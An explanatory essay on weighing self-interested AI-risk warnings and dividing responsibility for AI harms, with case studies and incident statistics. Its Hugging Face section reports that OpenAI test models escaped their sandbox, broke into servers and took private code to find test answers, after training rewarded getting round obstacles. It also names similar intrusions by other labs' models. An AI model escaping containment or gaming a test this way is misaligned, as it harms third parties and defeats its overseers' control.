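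Sacks and the other hosts of the podcast *All-In* suggested that September's alarm was a coordinated "psyop". Johnston suspected that the backlash was coordinated too. With the help of AI tools, Johnston used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". Posts using each line of attack became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most vocal accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, *All-In* or political groups such as Leading the Future.

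This is good evidence that people with money or power at stake promoted the backlash, but weaker evidence that they coordinated it. Coxon's post had 173 million views, so thousands of people would have responded at once without any plan. Johnston also began with accounts that made these attacks, so the results can't be used to estimate how many sceptics have ties to the industry. Some of the heaviest posters had no such ties that Johnston knew of. A fairer test would apply the same method to the accounts that spread Coxon's warning.

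Johnston is not neutral either. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that presses AI companies to keep their safety promises. OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to publicise AI risk, and that they deserve scepticism too.

The largest funder of those groups is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Sacks is right that these circles overlap, and a group with this funding should disclose it when it praises Anthropic. But some of the money comes from outside these circles. The Future of Life Institute,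 which gave Anthropic a C+, received its largest donation from Vitalik Buterin, in cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars.

### How much should a self-interested warning count?

A motive makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and a company then says that it is. How much should you change your mind? If p is your starting estimate, a the chance that the company would give the warning if the danger were real, and b the chance that it would give it anyway, your new estimate should be

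p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

If the company would warn people 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, because fear helps it to sell shares, your estimate stays at 10%. If it would warn them 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, your estimate rises to 14%. Likewise, if Huang would call the risk zero whatever the facts were, his statement is no reason to feel safer or less safe.

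Warnings are more credible when people stand to lose money by giving them, because fewer will do so insincerely. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as he put it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI too. Daniel Kokotajlo took a bigger risk in 2024, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He could have lost shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the demand.

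Such sacrifices show that people believe what they say, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose 20% of people in Coxon's position would resign like this if the danger were real. If only 2% would do so when it wasn't, a resignation should raise your estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 10% to 53%. If 10% would do so when it wasn't, because they had misjudged the risk, your estimate should rise only to 18%. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so the second case may well be closer to the truth. That is a reason to consider what insiders have seen, such as models that detect when they are being tested, as well as how frightened the insiders are.

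Companies find it harder to send a convincing signal. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its risks, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His solution is to give outside evaluators desks inside the company. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. If they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the company's funders pay them properly, they will depend on those funders. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there. Anthropic would send a stronger signal by supporting government-paid evaluators it can't remove, or by depositing a large sum that it would lose if it broke a safety promise.

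Sceptics could also make commitments that would hurt them if they were wrong. Huang told an interviewer that if AI companies insist their products can't be controlled, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). He could say in advance which test results would persuade him that the products can't be controlled. He also wants courts to hold companies responsible under existing law. Someone certain that AI won't cause a catastrophe should expect to lose nothing by promising to pay for one. No one could collect damages after human extinction, but Nvidia could agree to pay part of the damages if AI agents running on its chips shut down a country's hospitals.

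## How can responsibility for AI risk be divided among actors?

If AI agents running on Nvidia's chips shut down a country's hospitals, Nvidia would be one of many contributors. Another company would have trained the agents, a hospital supplier might have deployed them, and a government might have rejected a law that could have stopped them. How much blame each deserves depends on what makes someone responsible, and people who argue about AI risk use different standards, often without saying so.

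### The candidates

| Actor | What it adds to the danger | Its usual defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-focused developers, such as Anthropic | Build frontier models and put pressure on rivals | Someone less careful would lead instead |
| Other frontier developers, such as Meta | Do the same, often with weaker precautions | The benefits are larger than the harms |
| Publishers of open-weight models, such as Moonshot | Release copies that nobody can recall | Similar tools already exist |
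| Chip suppliers and investors | Provide hardware and money | They don't decide what developers build |
| Governments | Leave gaps in the law or encourage a race | Strict rules would help rival countries |
| Businesses that deploy AI | Use models where mistakes hurt people | They relied on the developer |
| Malicious users | Commit the fraud or the attack | Usually none |
| AI systems | Take harmful actions that nobody asked for | None, since nobody can sue or fine a model |

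Some companies belong in several rows. Google develops frontier models, designs chips, deploys AI in its own products and owns part of Anthropic.

In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei discussed authoritarian governments and then wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", making no exception for his own company, Anthropic. AI companies control large data centres, train the best models, know most about how to use them and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of people. He wrote that a company could use its products to brainwash its users. This could happen without an accident or a race. Solving every technical problem of alignment would make a company more dangerous in this respect, because its models would reliably do what its leaders wanted.

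AI systems are the oddest candidates for responsibility, because they can cause harm that no one intended but can't be meaningfully punished with a fine or a prison sentence. The law has dealt with a similar problem for centuries in the case of dangerous animals. If a tiger escapes and mauls someone, its keeper is liable, even if the keeper was careful.

### Four tests of responsibility

Suppose a driver leaves a car running outside a shop, and a thief takes it and hits a cyclist. Who is responsible?

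The *direct-cause test* places responsibility on whoever did the harm, which is the thief. The *absence test* places it on anyone without whom the harm would not have happened, which includes both the thief and the driver. The *cheapest-prevention test* places it on whoever could have prevented the harm most easily, which is the driver, who only had to turn a key. The *knowledge test* places it on people who knew of the danger, which includes the driver if the shopkeeper had just warned about thieves.

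The direct-cause test is the easiest to apply, but it assigns responsibility only to whoever took the last step before the harm. With AI, that is often a criminal nobody can catch or a model, which can't be punished.

The absence test applies the idea of counterfactual impact to a particular harm. The dispute over how much Anthropic's founders sped up AI's arrival uses it, and so does the marginal-risk test for open models. Its weakness is that it can make everyone responsible or no one. If an attack needed a hacker, a model and a chip, removing any one of them would have prevented it. But if the hacker could have used any of five models equally well, removing one developer would have changed nothing.

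Economists have a way of sharing out responsibility in such cases, the *Shapley value*. Imagine the actors arriving in random order, and assign the harm to whoever's arrival first makes it possible. An actor's share is how often this happens to it across all the possible orders. For one malicious user and n developers, any of whose models would do, the shares are

user: n / (n + 1); each developer: 1 / [n(n + 1)].

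With one developer, the user and the developer each get half the responsibility, but with five, the user gets 83% and each developer gets about 3%. A developer's share can therefore fall just because it has competitors, even if its product is no safer. The method also gives a share to developers whose models the attacker never used. It divides a total consistently, but few people would accept it as a complete account of blame.

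The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the cheapest-prevention test famous in 1970. American judges had already used a related rule, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. If cutting a dangerous test off from the internet costs a company $1 million and has a 5% chance of preventing $50 million of damage, the company should pay, because the precaution is worth $2.5 million. The cheapest-prevention test is good at reducing future harm, but it can be unfair because the victim is sometimes the person who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost.

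The knowledge test explains much of the anger at tobacco companies, which had evidence that smoking caused cancer and denied it in public. Used alone, the test rewards people for not investigating risks. A developer that never checked its models for dangerous abilities, for example, could claim to be innocent. Courts therefore usually ask what someone *should* have known as well as what they did know.

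### What experts say about who is responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in several rounds and asked them who was responsible for dealing with 24 types of AI risk. Their definition of responsibility combined an obligation to act, the capability to do so, and causal influence on the harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

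The experts assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning the bodies that make or enforce laws and standards. They thought users and the wider public were the most vulnerable. They also ranked competition between developers or states among the five risks likely to do the most severe harm by 2030.

The survey is useful evidence that specialists hold governments responsible. But a high score doesn't necessarily imply blame, since a fire brigade has the obligation and the capability to put out fires it didn't start. The survey also grouped all general-purpose developers together, so it can't show whether the experts considered Anthropic more or less responsible than xAI. It had no separate category for malicious users or AI systems.

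### How researchers classify the causes of AI risk

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the largest attempt to sort AI risks by cause. Of its 1,725 risk descriptions, collected from 74 documents, 1,480 could be classified by who or what causes the harm, whether the cause is intentional, and when it happens.

| Question | Share of the classified risks |
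| --- | --- |
| **Entity:** whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI system 42%, human 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| **Intent:** is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unclear about 30% |
| **Timing:** does it happen before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, both or unclear 25% |

The near tie between AI and humans reflects what people have written about AI risk. A risk that thirty documents describe can appear thirty times, however unlikely it is, and Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood or severity. They also haven't yet checked whether outside readers would sort the risks the same way.

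The bigger problem for dividing responsibility is that the label "human" puts a fraudster, a chief executive who cuts testing short and a minister who blocks a law in one category. Assigning harm to "AI" is a version of the direct-cause test, because it leaves out whoever chose to train the model and give it access to other systems.

### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database lists events that have already happened, which its volunteers and staff collect from news reports and public submissions. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the roundup for the previous three months. The largest groups among the 148 were scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence operations, with 25. Another 11 concerned AI agents, hacking and similar misuse.

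The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify AI incidents. Its *AI Incident Tracker* records the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the "alleged developer", among other things. *How is AI harming us?* puts the total at 1,600 incidents. According to the initiative, about half had an intentional cause, and the most common domain was malicious actors, mostly people committing fraud. The tracker also shows that the share of incidents with human rather than AI causes has risen every year since 2021.

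Incident records may understate developers' part in the problem relative to that of bad users, because fraud has victims who notice and complain, while hardly anyone outside a company can see what its models do during training. Only 2% of the recorded incidents happened before deployment, compared with 13% of the risks in the repository. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024, warned that internal incidents at developers, businesses and government bodies were missing or under-represented because these organisations disclose so little.

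The severity ratings are also shaky. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Language models agreed with the experts' final verdict about as well as the experts had agreed with each other, which is reassuring about the models but doesn't show that the ratings are reliable. The tracker's current classifier and its likely replacement are both Claude models, so an Anthropic product helps classify incidents involving Anthropic and its rivals.

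Databases like these are good for finding cases. To assign responsibility, someone has to look at the cases one at a time.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) admitted this on 21 July. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and, Mondaq recounts, had reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

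AI systems caused this harm directly, and no person told them to. OpenAI could have prevented it with little effort, because it had been warned. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

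OpenAI bears slightly less responsibility under the absence test. Without OpenAI, this intrusion would not have happened, but something like it probably would have. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, note that Anthropic's models also entered the systems of three organisations during security tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case. The problem therefore looks like one of industry practice, though that doesn't excuse anyone who ignored an alarm.

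OpenAI has faced few legal consequences so far. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, saw "no malicious intent" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that he decided against legal action for now but wanted lawmakers to deal with this kind of intrusion. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to keep its documents.

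The main American law against hacking requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the same acts would probably have been illegal if a person had committed them. So a company may face less criminal risk when its model breaks into a computer than when its employee does. That would be an odd incentive for an industry that is replacing employees with models. Victims could still sue for negligence, which depends on carelessness rather than intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that they might sue the company that made an agent, the one that deployed it or the one that suffered the breach. These companies could then claim against each other, so a court can divide responsibility among them.

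### The hackers who used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group of hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic was confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack.

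The hackers are responsible under the direct-cause test, even though Claude did most of the work. They chose the targets and knew what they were doing. They would probably have attacked some of these organisations anyway, either with another company's model or without AI, as state hackers have done for decades. Without Anthropic, the attacks might have been fewer or later, but nobody can say by how much.

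The answer is different if responsibility falls on whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. The hackers could simply have chosen not to carry out the attacks, but blaming them does little good if no court can reach them. Anthropic could watch for suspicious accounts, and it did eventually catch these. It also knew about the general danger, having reported three months earlier that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Whether it should have caught the hackers sooner depends on how hard they were to tell apart from the many legitimate security workers who use Claude, which outsiders can't judge.

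Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the victims and worked with the authorities. Almost everything the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic, which had reason to present itself as vigilant, though the public would know even less if the company had said nothing.

### The deaths behind the Character.AI suits

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to Character.AI's chatbots. A family in Colorado sued the following year over the death of their 13-year-old daughter. The families alleged that the chatbots had formed intense emotional relationships with the children and failed to get them help.

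No single test determines who is responsible in this case. A suicide usually has many causes, and no court decided whether the chatbots were among them. Without Character.AI, the children might have been safe, or they might have turned to another chatbot. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old filed a similar suit against OpenAI.

It is much easier to tell who could have prevented the harm. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company lost some users, but the change shows that it could have acted earlier. Parents would have found it harder to prevent the harm, since few knew what the chatbots were telling their children. The founders had reason to know that chatbots could go wrong, because they had left Google after it declined to release the one they built there.

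The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the families' suits on undisclosed terms. In October Character.AI announced its bankruptcy, and in December it said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform. Google, which had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, is in much better financial condition. Anyone with a new claim who can recover money only from Character.AI will have to compete with its other creditors. A small company can do more harm than it can pay for, which is one reason to ask what its investors and partners knew.

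### The weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. They told the US government about the weaknesses but did not publish the details. These findings are separate from the results on newer, quantum-resistant methods that Anthropic published on 30 November. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research.

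No one is known to have been harmed, so the direct-cause test doesn't apply. The companies didn't create the weaknesses, but finding a flaw can be dangerous because the details can leak. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that directs internet traffic and kept it secret while software makers prepared a fix. The details leaked about two weeks after the fix was released, before everyone had installed it.

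The absence of either company probably would not have prevented the danger for long, because both were doing this work and other developers are usually only months behind. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

The two companies could reduce the risk for now, with little effort, by keeping quiet. In the longer run, only the organisations that use the old methods can remove the risk, by replacing those methods, which may take years. These organisations can't set sensible priorities unless someone tells them enough about what is weak. Under the knowledge test, the companies and the government now have a duty they didn't have before the discovery.

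### How the verdict changes with the test

| Case | Direct cause | Absence would have prevented it | Cheapest prevention | Knew of the danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's models | OpenAI, though others had similar incidents | OpenAI | OpenAI, which had warnings from about May |
| Misuse of Claude | The hackers, using Claude | The hackers and their sponsor; Anthropic only in part | Anthropic, and targets with weak security | The hackers; Anthropic in general terms |
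| Character.AI | Disputed | Possibly Character.AI | Character.AI | Its founders, at least in general terms |
| Cryptography | No known harm | Probably no single company | Both companies now; users of the old methods later | Both companies and the US government |

The case against OpenAI over Hugging Face is the strongest of the four, because nearly every test places responsibility on the company or its models. The tests conflict most over the misuse of Claude, so people can choose the cheapest-prevention test to call Anthropic reckless or the direct-cause test to defend it.

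The table leaves out chip suppliers and investors. The developers needed their chips and money, but could usually have got them from someone else. Nvidia is harder to replace than most investors, so it bears more responsibility under the absence test. Governments could arguably be listed in the cheapest-prevention column in every row. A government rule requiring outsiders to check a hacking test before it starts would have cost very little compared with the damage at Hugging Face.

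The right test depends on why responsibility is being assigned. A court that wants to punish someone should consider who acted and what they knew. A legislature that wants fewer accidents should put the burden on whoever can easily prevent them, even if they are not especially blameworthy. Someone deciding whether to found, fund or join an AI company needs the absence test to know what difference their choice will make. Huang's view that courts should hold companies to existing law and Ellen's complaint that Anthropic's founders sped up AI address different questions, so both could be right.

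### Why raw counts mislead

It is tempting to avoid these difficulties by counting each company's incidents. But a public count depends on four things multiplied together:

published incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share noticed × share published.

Suppose a careful company has 100 serious incidents in a year, notices 80 and publishes 40. A careless one has 200, notices 40 and publishes 4. Judged by published incidents, the careful company will appear ten times as dangerous, though it had half as many incidents.

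This problem already arises in practice. The public knows about the hackers who used Claude because Anthropic monitors its users and published what it found. If the hackers had run an open model on their own computers, the public might never have linked the attack to the model's publisher. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, perhaps partly because it prompted them to check. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no such incidents, or may not have checked. Even OpenAI's long technical report left some questions unanswered, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

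The researchers who keep the databases also affect the totals. At least a dozen of the 148 entries in the summer batch concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton explains that he noticed reports about its election and then looked for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company. Definitions affect the totals just as much. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards, ten times as many as MIT's tracker. One recent entry is a study in which agents developed their own shorthand in a simulation and no one was harmed.

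Products also differ greatly in how many people use them. Among the first 122 entries in the summer batch, eleven titles name ChatGPT or the model behind it, and one names Claude. Most of those incidents date from 2025 or early 2026, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users and Claude probably had tens of millions, so the rate of incidents per user could easily have been about the same. The two products also attract different people, and a tool that programmers use at work will see fewer lawsuits involving lonely teenagers, whatever its design.

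Robotaxis show how much the right denominator can change an estimate of risk. Six of the same 122 titles name Waymo, more than any other car company. But in Waymo's own comparison, covering 127 million miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The OECD points out that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but total AI news is a poor denominator because a stock market boom can increase AI coverage without making anyone safer.

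Past incidents are even less informative about rare catastrophes. Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release without one. If the yearly risk p had been constant, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^4, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 53%. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 60%, but very weak evidence for distinguishing a risk of 10% from one of 0.01%. Today's models are also far more capable than those of 2022. And one catastrophe could do more harm than all 1,600 incidents in the tracker combined, so a developer with many small failures may add less risk than one with few failures but poor control of its best model.

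### What a fair comparison would need

Representative Greg Casar responded to the Hugging Face break-in by calling for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and regular independent testing, as The National (2026) reported. Both measures would help. If every developer had to report the same kinds of incident, including those during training and testing, a company would no longer look worse than its rivals for being honest. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but comparing developers would also require reports of less serious incidents.

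Reports of near misses are especially useful because near misses are much more common than disasters. American pilots and air traffic controllers send around 100,000 confidential reports a year to a system that NASA runs, and regulators usually waive penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly. A similar system could take reports from AI engineers who see an agent leave its test environment.

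Developers would also have to publish how much people use their models and for what. They might report the number of chatbot conversations by age group and the number of hours agents work with internet access, including work inside the company, where the most capable models run first.

Outside auditors could then estimate how many incidents each company misses. Biologists do this with fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If a company's own monitors find 40 incidents in a set of records, auditors searching separately find 30, and 20 are on both lists, the total is probably about

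40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the two searches found 50 incidents, so both missed about 10. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same kinds of incident, which is likely when a model is good at hiding what it does. But it would still show which companies are barely looking. More than two people should rate the severity of incidents, and they should not know which company was involved.

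None of this would measure what would have happened without a particular company. For misuse, researchers can partly estimate this with experiments that give some people a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare what each group manages to do. For the race between developers, they would need to know why companies launched when they did. Internal emails and testing schedules would help, but outsiders have mostly seen such records through lawsuits.
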